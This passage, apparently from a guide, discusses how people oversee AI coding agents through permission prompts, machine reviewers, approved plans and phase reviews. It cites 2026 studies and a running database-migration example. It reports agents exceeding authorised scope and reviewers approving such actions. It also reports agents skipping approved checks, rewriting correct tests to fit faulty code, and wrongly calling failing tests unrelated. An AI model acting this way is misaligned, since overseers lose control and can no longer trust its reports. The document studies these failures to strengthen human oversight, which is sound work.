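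Independent researchers found the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer agreed. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. The reviewer for OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35.

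For 132 of these 143 actions, the rule that the action broke appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up. Yang, Zhou and colleagues then added one sentence stating which files, services or branches the user meant and resubmitted the same actions. The three reviewers now missed between 8% and 26% of them and blocked far fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence in their instructions, none proposed an action outside the permitted scope.

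The original miss rates are therefore a harsh measure of the reviewers, which had no access to the rule. But a human user would have known whose files they meant. Machine reviewers are weakest on proposals that would work as described but that the user doesn't want, which is where an attentive user can add the most. The remaining errors had other causes. For example, Codex's reviewer sometimes judged that an action lacked authorisation but approved it because the potential harm seemed limited.

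Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use by having a model grade for harm the sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the machine reviewer. "Serious" meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database.

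This comparison has a selection problem because it covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of machine-reviewed ones, the serious cases among them would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all machine-reviewed ones, reversing the order. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

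Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it said the reviewer might be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. This advice fits its experiment only if whoever reviews those changes is much more careful than the average tester, so a company that follows it has to create the conditions for such care.

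### Whether fewer or different prompts would help

The most common proposal is to ask people less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should reach a human reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, supports asking less often with a model in which every request uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention. In the model, a system that sends a reviewer five hundred requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five. These results come from simulation, so they show what happens if attention runs out this way, but not how quickly it runs out in real reviewers. The Singapore document also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

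An experiment with people gives less support to the idea that repeated prompts weaken review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching ones. For another group, a model approved 8 of the acceptable actions, leaving participants to review 10, including all 7 overreaching ones. They stopped 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

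People with fewer prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, versus 8 in the other group, though the prompts the model removed may have been the quickest to answer. They didn't stop more overreach despite the extra time. A third group wrote rules in advance and did worst, stopping about 40% of overreaching actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

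All three groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, and a large share of them deserved a refusal. Eighteen prompts may also be too few for habituation to develop, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from cutting several hundred prompts to ten. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people who approved every action individually, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the call. But fewer prompts would have had a limited effect in Anthropic's experiment too. If all the testers had stayed as alert as they were early in a session, they would have caught about 17% of the dangerous commands.

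Varying the prompts addresses habituation more directly, and the phone experiment suggests that the benefit can last for weeks. But it helps only people who would recognise the danger if they looked. The students knew which four permissions to refuse, whereas a developer can read an unfamiliar command carefully and still not know what it will delete.

It may be better to reserve a distinctive appearance for risky commands, since warnings that looked different from routine messages kept their effect. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues designed warnings that draw the eye to the most important information or briefly disable the dangerous option. But a coding tool can highlight risky commands only if a machine reviewer or a good set of rules has first identified them.

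Machine screening removes the cause of habituation by taking routine commands away from people. It doesn't make people better at judging the remaining commands, and the 800 approvals in Anthropic's experiment show the danger of sending those back as ordinary prompts. Claude Code's reviewer therefore never approves some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave the reviewed mode or run the command personally. This takes more deliberate effort than a click, although nobody seems to have tested whether it leads to better decisions.

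None of these changes removes the pressure to hurry. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers between tasks, dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and separating the person who reviews an agent's work from the person who benefits from its approval. Most developers approve their own agents' commands, so every delay holds up their own work. Having a second person review every test run would be impractical, but it might be feasible for a few important decisions.

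In the database migration, a machine reviewer could handle the hundreds of commands that copy records and run tests. For the final deletion, the company could add a rule to its request that the agent must not delete anything that exists only in the old database. This would state what the user wants, as the added sentence did in the maintenance tasks. But the reviewer can't see what either database holds, so someone has to have the agent compare the two and check the result before allowing the deletion.

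## Approving a plan before the work starts

The migration agent chooses which tables to copy when it writes its plan, before it asks for permission to run the copying script. An approver who sees only the script is unlikely to notice that the payment terms are missing. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor therefore offer a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project, writes out what it intends to do, and waits for approval before changing anything.

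### What a plan can settle

An accepted plan can set the goal, scope, method and order of the work. In the migration, the goal is that the company's programs work on the new database, and the scope is the 140 tables to move. The method might be to copy everything overnight instead of running both databases side by side for a month. The rehearsal comes before the switchover. Before the work starts, the approver can change any of these with a sentence.

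When approvers review a plan, they can't settle questions that nobody knows to ask yet. For example, the agent may discover during the rehearsal that two programs store dates differently, and someone will then have to decide which format to keep. A plan also includes little detail about how the agent will carry out each step. "Copy the customer table" could describe either a careful script or one that cuts off long addresses.

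Correcting a plan takes less effort than correcting the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who put effort into planning to avoid reviews and repairs later. One found that an agent given new directions halfway through didn't get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Refusing is also easiest before the work starts. The old database is still running and the agent hasn't rewritten any programs, so the approver doesn't yet face a take-it-or-leave-it choice.

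A plan is also much shorter than the work it describes. One of the ten software practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) had tried working without plans and ended up with "a huge changeset that I cannot review".

But people don't always read even a short plan. Six of those ten practitioners skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to check the result. Practitioners also tended to check whether the agent had understood the request, which is easier than checking whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that depended on a connection between two systems, but a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki made that connection impossible. An approver who reads the migration plan mainly to check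 the agent's understanding will see that it has understood "move our customer records" and approve the plan.

### What a 39% rejection rate means

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. The gap suggests that people engage more with plans than with permission prompts, but a rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

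Many rejections may only refine a preference. Felder and colleagues recorded the requests 16 developers made while reviewing plans in the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Of 54 separate requests, 12 concerned the plan's presentation, 11 asked for clarification, and 8 were about how the agent should run the session. Only 7 corrected or added a software requirement. A count of rejections does not distinguish a plan sent back for a clearer list of steps from one sent back because it omits billing.

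Plans and prompts also differ in how often they need changing. Suppose a reviewer stops 60% of the proposals that need changing and wrongly stops 2% of the rest. If 64% of plans and 1.7% of prompts need changing, the rejection rates are

$$0.64(0.60)+0.36(0.02)\approx 39\%,\qquad 0.017(0.60)+0.983(0.02)\approx 3\%.$$

A reviewer who was equally careful in both cases would produce the gap that Anthropic reports. The low catch rate in Anthropic's prompt experiment makes it unlikely that people are that careful with prompts, but the rejection rates alone can't rule it out.

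Rejection rates also vary between systems. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, which shows engineers a coding plan for approval before it writes any code. In real use, engineers approved 82% of its plans. The difference from Claude Code could come from plan quality, task difficulty, or what each system counts as a rejection.

### What happens when people edit good and bad plans

Researchers can only tell whether people improve plans if they already know how good the plans are. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks in a simulation and an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. Three of the assistant's plans were flawed and three correct.

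The experiment used a two-by-two design, varying whether participants could edit the plans and whether they could correct the assistant's actions as it carried out the plan. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The last column below gives the share of participants who couldn't edit the plan and didn't trust it, as a percentage of all those who couldn't edit. Ranges span the groups that could and couldn't correct the assistant's actions.

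| Task | Score of the original plan | Average score after editing | Distrusted the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–20% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 3–6% |
| Return flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 13–16% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 19% |

Editing helped only with the worst plan, which put both currency exchanges into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one exchange. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but the share of correct outcomes rose only from zero to between 10% and 13%. For the alarms, where the original plan was perfect, editing reduced correct outcomes from around 92% to around 79%.

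Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. A high intervention rate, like Claude Code's 39%, can therefore accompany plans that are no better on average, or slightly worse.

Participants also distrusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones. Averaged across the groups that couldn't edit, the rate was about 13% for both, which gives a sensitivity index d′ of zero. This measure is somewhat harsh, because a flawed plan could still work. When the assistant handled the credit card payment by itself, it got the right result 78% of the time, so trusting that plan was reasonable. But at least 80% of participants also trusted the currency plan, which failed every time.

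The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. Its plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which no review of the plan could have caught. With automatic planning and execution, 6% of participants got a correct outcome. When participants could step in during execution, this rose to 23%.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from editing. Participants had just learned the assistant's unusual rules for writing plans, and they were handling somebody else's errands for small bonuses. They also had to rewrite the steps themselves, whereas approvers today can ask the agent to do it. Developers who were given a choice by Felder and colleagues left 56 comments and made only two direct edits. Asking the agent to make the change should prevent some clumsy edits, but it doesn't help an approver who hasn't noticed the flaw.

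### When the plan stands in for the work

Mitchell and colleagues draw on Dhanorkar's interviews with 17 developers to warn about developers who treat a plan as a faithful guide to the agent's work. When reviewing finished work, at least five of the 17 judged the agent's output by the apparent quality of its plan, which saved them from reading all the code. One said of the agent's work after planning, "I don't care what it does in between." Participants also rarely watched their agents work, so they had no other way to notice a departure from the plan.

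One of Felder's interviewees did much the same, barely reviewing the finished code after reading the plan. Neither set of interviews can show how common this habit is. Twelve of Dhanorkar's participants worked at the researchers' own company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, for which skimming the finished code may be reasonable.

Approving a plan first could leave the approver of a long task with less control if they then check the result less thoroughly. Suppose an administrator used to spend two hours checking a finished migration and now spends twenty minutes on the plan and ten on the result. This saves time and lets the administrator redirect the work earlier if the agent follows the plan. But if the agent departs from it, the administrator has spent most of the review on a document that doesn't describe what happened.

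### How agents depart from approved plans

Felder and colleagues tested whether agents do what people have approved. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for an open-source bookmark manager, one in the ordinary plan mode and the other in Waypoint, the researchers' own tool, whose plans set out assumptions, decisions and tests. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision, and the researchers checked the results for 51 commitments that the developers had added during review.

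Agents kept 11 of 18 commitments from the ordinary plans and 31 of 33 from the Waypoint plans. All 32 implementations passed every test the researchers had written for the two features, even though one implementation had stopped halfway and never built the planned web and mobile screens. An approver who relied on those tests would have thought it was complete.

Six of the seven broken commitments in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small increments. One developer had asked the agent to compare its finished work with every requirement. The agent included this check in the plan but never did it. Approvers rely on such checks to reveal other mistakes. If the approver of the migration adds "run the month-end programs during the rehearsal" to the plan, the agent may skip that step too.

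Waypoint's better record may not come from its plans alone. It also instructs the agent to attach evidence to each test as it works, and the developers made different commitments in the two tools. The extra structure took time. Review and revision averaged 18 minutes instead of 8, and the agents took about 22 minutes to carry out the plans instead of 15. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they scored no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. The experiment can't show whether Waypoint helps people catch bad plans, because nobody planted errors in the plans.

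*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why agents drop steps. The study covered 21,120 attempts by an agent to fix software bugs, using four models that are now fairly old. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it, and test the fix. No person had approved these plans, but as with an approved plan, nothing forced the agent to follow them. The researchers suspect that the plan has less influence on the agent's next step as error messages and file contents accumulate in its working memory. Repeating the plan every five steps led to more successful fixes with all four models, though only one clearly followed the plan more closely.

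Their compliance score is

$$(c \times o \times f)^{1/3},$$

where c is the share of planned phases that the agent performed, o is the share that it performed in the planned order, and f falls below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. Suppose the migration plan has four phases: build, rehearse, switch over and delete. An agent that skips the rehearsal gets 3/4 for c, 3/4 for o and 1 for f, so its score is about 0.83. It would get the same score for skipping the deletion, which would do no harm at all. A company that monitors compliance therefore needs to know which step is missing as well as how many.

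Leaving a step out of the plan can also discourage an agent from taking it. Two of the four models reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only the reproduction step. So if an approver notices that a plan has no month-end test, it's risky to assume that a capable agent will run one anyway.

Departing from the plan can be useful, however. Each of the models fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. In the cases the researchers examined, the agent followed its plan's requirement to reproduce the bug first, but wrote a faulty test and kept trying to pass it. Forcing an agent to follow every line of its plan would make failures like this more common. It's better to let the agent adapt, and have it return to the approver when a change affects something the approver cared about.

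Nobody seems to have measured how often agents depart from approved plans in everyday work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a model to find 6,623 failures in Reddit posts about agents from January 2025 to June 2026. Of these, 763 (11.5%) were departures from the expected course of work, such as an approved plan. A wider group that also includes ignored instructions fell from 31% to 21% of failures over the period, possibly because newer models follow instructions better. But people post about failures that they notice and find annoying. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the answers were unrelated to how often each failure appeared on Reddit. The posts show that users run into departures from plans, but the 11.5% doesn't measure how often agents depart from them.

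### A plan that gives the approver something to decide

The migration agent's original plan might read:

> I will move the 140 tables in use to the new database and skip the 200 unused ones. I will rehearse the move on a copy, switch over, and delete the old database two weeks later.

The approver can accept or reject this but has little to work with. Felder's Waypoint plans contain more to question. They state what is out of scope, what the agent couldn't inspect, which alternatives it rejected and how it will test each phase. If an assumption has no evidence behind it in the project's files, the plan must either include a test of it or explain what happens if it is false. Felder and colleagues also recommend asking for approval again when the terms of the plan change. Rewritten on these lines, the migration plan would look something like this:

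| Part | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Goal | Every program that uses the old database must work on the new one, including programs that run once a month or once a year. |
| Assumption | A table is unused if no program touched it between March 2 and 8. If this is wrong, deleting the old database will destroy records the company needs. |
| Not inspected | I couldn't open the finance department's job schedule. |
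| Rejected alternative | Copy all 340 tables. This would take one more night and cost about $30 a month in storage. I rejected it to keep the new database tidy. |
| Rejected alternative | Watch the old database for a full month before choosing the tables. I rejected this because it would delay the move by three weeks. |
| Limits | I will read the old database but not change it. I will use only the migration account and modify only the 31 programs on the attached list. My access ends on the day of the switchover. |
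| New approval needed | I will stop if a program connects to a skipped table, if I want to remove anything from the list of tables to copy, or if I can't run a planned test. I will also ask before deleting the old database. |

The first rejected alternative may be the most useful line, because an approver can act on it without knowing anything about databases. Even someone who has never heard of the payment terms table can see that $30 a month is worth paying to avoid guessing which tables matter. The agent made that trade-off in the original plan without mentioning it.

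The agent still chooses which alternatives to list, so the approver needs a way to find the ones it missed. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who have the agent interview them about missing details, and others who ask several agents for plans and see where the plans differ. The interview seems more promising for the migration. A second agent that read the same week of records would probably also conclude that the payment terms are unused, but an interview question such as "Which jobs run less than once a week?" might lead someone to mention the invoices.

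*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) lists four ways an agent can exceed its authority: using more data, using more tools, affecting more people or systems, and continuing for longer than the task allows. The limits cover all four. Stating the purpose of a task precisely can also help. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent under pressure from a series of messages contacted people outside its authorised group in 13 of 15 runs when its purpose was vague, and in 4 of 15 when its purpose was specific. But in every run, it searched for contacts more widely than its instructions allowed. The company should therefore enforce the limits where it can, for instance by giving the migration account read-only access to the old database.

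The conditions for a new approval also shouldn't depend on the agent's judgment alone. An agent that believes a table is unused may not recognise evidence that it was wrong, but the old database can automatically record any program that connects to a skipped table. The software that runs the agent can also block the switchover until it has the results of the month-end test, which is important because agents in Felder's experiment dropped tests more often than any other commitment.

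Too many conditions would bring back the stream of permission prompts that the plan was meant to replace. One way to choose them is to ask whether the approver might have decided differently had they known about the change at the start. Copying records in batches of 5,000 instead of 10,000 would almost certainly not have affected the decision, but leaving out another table might well have.

Even a good condition can be triggered too late. The invoicing program isn't on the list of 31, so it would still connect to the old database at the end of the month and set off the warning about skipped tables. But if the switchover happens early in the month, the deletion two weeks later could come before that warning. The approver should therefore also move the deletion to after the next invoices have gone out.

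## Reviewing finished work before the next phase

Agents sometimes drop parts of an approved plan or carry them out badly, so a company may also stop the agent at the end of each phase and ask someone to accept its work. The agent builds the next phase on the accepted work, so an error that the reviewer misses takes more work to correct later. The error also becomes harder to locate, because it may first cause trouble in a part of the system that is itself correct.

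In the migration, the build phase produces the new tables, the copying scripts, new versions of the company's programs, and a field mapping, which lists which old database field fills each field in the new database. Suppose a positive customer balance in the old database is money the customer owes. The agent designs the new database so that a positive balance is a credit and rewrites the payments program to match, but its field mapping copies the balances unchanged.

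The agent's tests still pass. One compares each copied balance with the original, and 200 equals 200. Another creates a test customer with a balance of zero, records a $50 payment and finds a credit of $50. The approver sees that every test passed and accepts the build. The rehearsal then compares row counts and checks that the programs run without errors, which they do.

At the switchover, the payments program starts working with real balances. A customer who owed $200 now appears to have a $200 credit, and paying the $200 raises that credit to $400 when the balance should be zero. Before the switchover, the agent could have fixed this by reversing the sign in the mapping and copying the records again. Reversing the sign now would turn the $400 credit into a $400 debt, so someone has to separate the copied part of every balance from the payments made since. The first complaints will probably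 be about payments, so people will start looking for the error in the payments program, even though it works as designed.

### What agents do with unchecked work

Agents rarely find such errors themselves. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features in stages, with each agent extending its own earlier code. Hidden tests scored every stage, but the agents never learned the results. The new behaviour worked in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

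Part of that gap may arise because an agent that fails one stage of a feature is worse at that feature. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave ten agents chains of 20 requests on real software projects. Agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. On requests that came after a mistake, the same models failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the human developers' code instead of their own faulty code.

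Agents did almost as well on their own code as on human code when their own code had passed the hidden tests, with an average difference of one point. A company can therefore let an agent build on its own work after a reliable check. The hidden tests provided that check in these experiments, but in the migration the approver has to do it, and people are much less reliable than the tests.

### How often people find silent defects

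A silent defect is an error in finished work that the available checks miss, like the wrong balances. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find such defects before handing work on. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first solution was correct for one task, silently defective for another and visibly broken for the third. The visibly broken solutions failed a set of hidden checks, and a comment explained the problem.

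Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before handing a task in, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Of the 71 silent defects with usable results, participants resolved 28 (39%). Most of the failures involved some checking:

| Step | Tasks that got this far | Failures at this step |
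|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 of 71 | 6 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. More than half of the 43 failures came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the example in the task description or asking the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the agent had to add up gym members' charges and refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

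That was the easiest defect, and 9 of 12 participants resolved it. Only 1 of 12 resolved the hardest, in which the code merged two gym classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Because the results varied so widely, the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The wrong balances resemble the refund task, but participants had a short brief that listed every requirement, whereas the migration approver has a report on 140 tables.

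Participants usually could not tell when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. A company would therefore learn very little from asking approvers "Are you confident that this is correct?" on a sign-off form.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more useful. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. Comparing ratings between participants was much less useful because people use the scale differently.

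Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so making every approver wait five more minutes wouldn't necessarily help. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

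The experiment probably exaggerates some problems and hides others. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. But each task involved a single function, which is far easier to review than a week's work. Dissanayake and colleagues also report how often participants caught faulty solutions, but not how often they "fixed" correct ones.

### Whether feedback or a recent failure helps

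After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They checked beyond the required tests about 91% of the time in both rounds. Their recognition of the defect improved most, from 31% of tasks to 54%.

The experiment is weak evidence that companies should show approvers their past mistakes. Nobody did the second round without feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice with the interface and the tasks. Participants may also have worked out what the experiment was about. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Approvers at work would also get feedback much later, if the company discovered the mistake at all.

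A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had been visibly broken, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came between the two. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and two more successes would have tripled the rate to 27%. The tasks also differed in difficulty and position, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. Over the whole round, participants resolved silent defects at about the same rate before meeting a visible failure (38.9%) as after (40%).

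If the effect is real, a company can't rely on an early failure to keep its approver alert through a long migration, because most phases will look successful and one success may be enough to make the approver less careful again.

### When there is too much work to read

Agents now produce more finished work than people can review in detail. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests on average as in early 2025. Total pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

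The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. About half still got an approval without a comment. Automated reviewers covered 84% by the end, up from 19%. Yet the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise.

The constant share of reverts seems to suggest that the lost reviews hadn't been catching much, but the number of reverts still rose because the total number of pull requests grew. He and his colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied each developer's reverts by about 1.4 and total pull requests by about 1.8.

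A change is also reversed only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. The faulty mapping would probably meet none of these conditions. Nobody would notice the problem until a customer complained, the complaint would suggest a fault in the payments program, and undoing the mapping after the switchover wouldn't restore the balances. The company would write a correction instead, and its reversion rate would stay at zero. Undoing a change also becomes less practical as more work builds on it, so reversion rates may miss the errors that do the most damage.

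He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes soon after each AI-written change and found no sign of a problem. But they looked only 7 or 14 days ahead and couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability, and conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

A company can sometimes accept work that nobody could read in full. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, supervised up to 64 agents at a time for 11 days and merged a change that added over a million lines. Bun's existing test suite, with about a million checks, was written in a third language, so the agents could run it on the new version. No tests were deleted or skipped, and Sumner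 confirmed that they were really running before accepting the work.

Bun's developers have since found and fixed 19 errors that the translation introduced and the tests missed, and there may be others that nobody has noticed. Most of the 19 were in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked an assumption also added a file to a list. The new language leaves such checks out of released versions, so the file never reached the list, although debugging versions worked normally.

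Sumner accepted the translation as the basis for further work before being confident enough to release it. A migration approver could similarly accept the build for the rehearsal but not yet for the switchover. The rehearsal could then begin without anyone treating the mapping as settled.

### Tests the agent did not write

An approver learns little from hearing that an agent's own tests passed. In the staged features, the agent's own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. As the balance tests show, an agent that misunderstands the task can make the same mistake in both its code and its tests.

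*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) describes how a model that repairs tests and code together may rewrite a correct test to match faulty code. An approver should therefore ask whether the agent changed any existing tests, as well as whether the tests pass.

An agent's explanation for a failing test also needs checking. Wang and colleagues recorded 367 stages that ended with one of the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated or already existed, but it had checked this on the earlier code in only 23 of those. An approver who receives such an explanation can ask to see the same test run on the code from before the phase.

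The tests have to cover earlier phases too. Of 273 runs that passed the check for the last stage, 69 (25%) failed a test of the whole feature.

Migrations are easier to check than new software because the old system shows what the right answers are. The company could run last month's payments through both systems and compare what each customer owes at the end. The agent can help set up the comparison, but the expected results come from the old system, not from the agent's understanding of it.

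### Acceptance criteria fixed beforehand

A criterion written before the work starts can't be influenced by the finished code. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested this idea on three small programs, including a room-booking service. One model built each program and wrote tests for it. A second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the first one's conversation, wrote tests from the specification alone. After these tests were frozen, the second copy read the code and added more. The researchers planted 46 faults to see which tests would reveal them.

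On average, the builder's own tests detected 85.1% of the faults, the tests written from the specification alone detected 90.6%, and the two-step method detected 95.4%. Most of the faults that some methods caught and others missed were in behaviour that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. All of these methods did equally well on one of the three programs.

Writing tests first also revealed questions the specification had left open, and at least one came up in 91% of runs. A company would want to hear questions like "Does a positive balance mean a debt or a credit?" before the build phase.

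The evidence has two main gaps. Every program the builder produced was correct, so the experiment measured how well tests find planted faults, which may differ from the mistakes agents make. The specifications were also unusually precise, and Sion and April list data migrations among the unsolved problems. They recommend that a person approve a list of what the finished work must demonstrate, but didn't test whether such a list improves people's decisions.

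For the balances, the criteria might look like this:

| Criterion written before the build phase | Result with the faulty mapping |
|---|---|
| Both databases contain the same number of customers | Passes |
| Every copied balance equals the original | Passes |
| A customer who owes $200 and pays $200 has a balance of zero | Fails, because the balance is 400 |
| After replaying last month's payments, each customer owes the same in both systems | Fails for everyone who didn't start the month at zero |

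The second criterion is harmful because a correct mapping would fail it. Criteria fixed in advance can still be wrong and block good work. In the experiment, using the frozen and added tests as an automatic release gate would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Correcting a fault in the researchers' testing software reduced this to 8. Someone should therefore look at any test that the agent disputes.

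Criteria are more likely to be right if they describe what the company cares about, such as how much each customer owes. Whoever handles customer accounts could write the third criterion without knowing how either database stores a balance.

### Checking a sample

When there is too much work to read, an approver can check some of it closely. If a share p of records is wrong and the approver picks n at random, the chance that at least one wrong record is in the sample is

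$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 1% of records are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including a wrong one, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. If 8% of the company's customers have a nonzero balance and all of those balances are wrong, a random sample of 50 customers has about a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

The approver may still not notice anything, because a balance of 200 in the old database looks right next to 200 in the new one. A better check is to choose ten customers who owe money, record a full payment for each in the rehearsal copy, and see whether their balances reach zero. Choosing the customers is better for testing a particular worry than sampling at random, which helps estimate how common errors are.

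The approver should choose which records to check, because an agent's examples may come from the cases it already had in mind. There is little direct evidence on sampling agents' work. Before Bun's agents translated all 1,448 files, Sumner had them try the process on three, and later compared many of the old and new files by eye. But Sumner doesn't say which errors this reading caught, so we can't tell from this example how large a sample is enough.

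### Independent reviewers

The evidence for using another model as the reviewer is mixed. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished code, half of it wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time. The more lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the stricter ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

The fresh-context verifiers did much better, perhaps because they were looking for planted faults in small programs with precise specifications. The wrong code in the other experiment contained mistakes that agents had made and failed to notice, which seems closer to what an approver will face. Using another company's model doesn't guarantee an improvement either. The only one Sion and April tried detected 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests.

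For Bun, at least two separate copies of Claude reviewed each change, with detailed translation rules to check against. They saw the change without the reasoning behind it and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner shows several serious memory errors they caught, but doesn't report how many they missed or how many of their objections were mistaken. A model reviewer is therefore most useful for producing specific objections that someone can test, and a verdict of "no problems found" should carry little weight.

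A human reviewer helps most when they know something the agent doesn't. For example, someone from the accounts department could spot a debtor with a credit balance in seconds, while a second database administrator might only confirm that the copy is exact.

### What to tell the agent after a rejection

A rejection helps more if it includes the evidence. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair after each failed request, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. For two of the models, one round of feedback that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds that didn't. "A customer who owed $200 and paid $200 now has a balance of 400" is therefore a better rejection than "The balances look wrong."

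Approvers also don't need to be certain before they object. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, the agents made unnecessary repairs, but the work still functioned about 98% of the time afterward. Wrongly rejecting work does take up time, and rejecting half of all correct work cancelled most of the benefit of checking.

Real repairs carried a larger risk, since runs with a repair round were 3 to 9 percentage points more likely to break something that had worked. After the agent corrects the sign in the mapping, the approver should have it copy the records again and rerun every test, including those the first version passed.

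## Approving actions that are hard to undo

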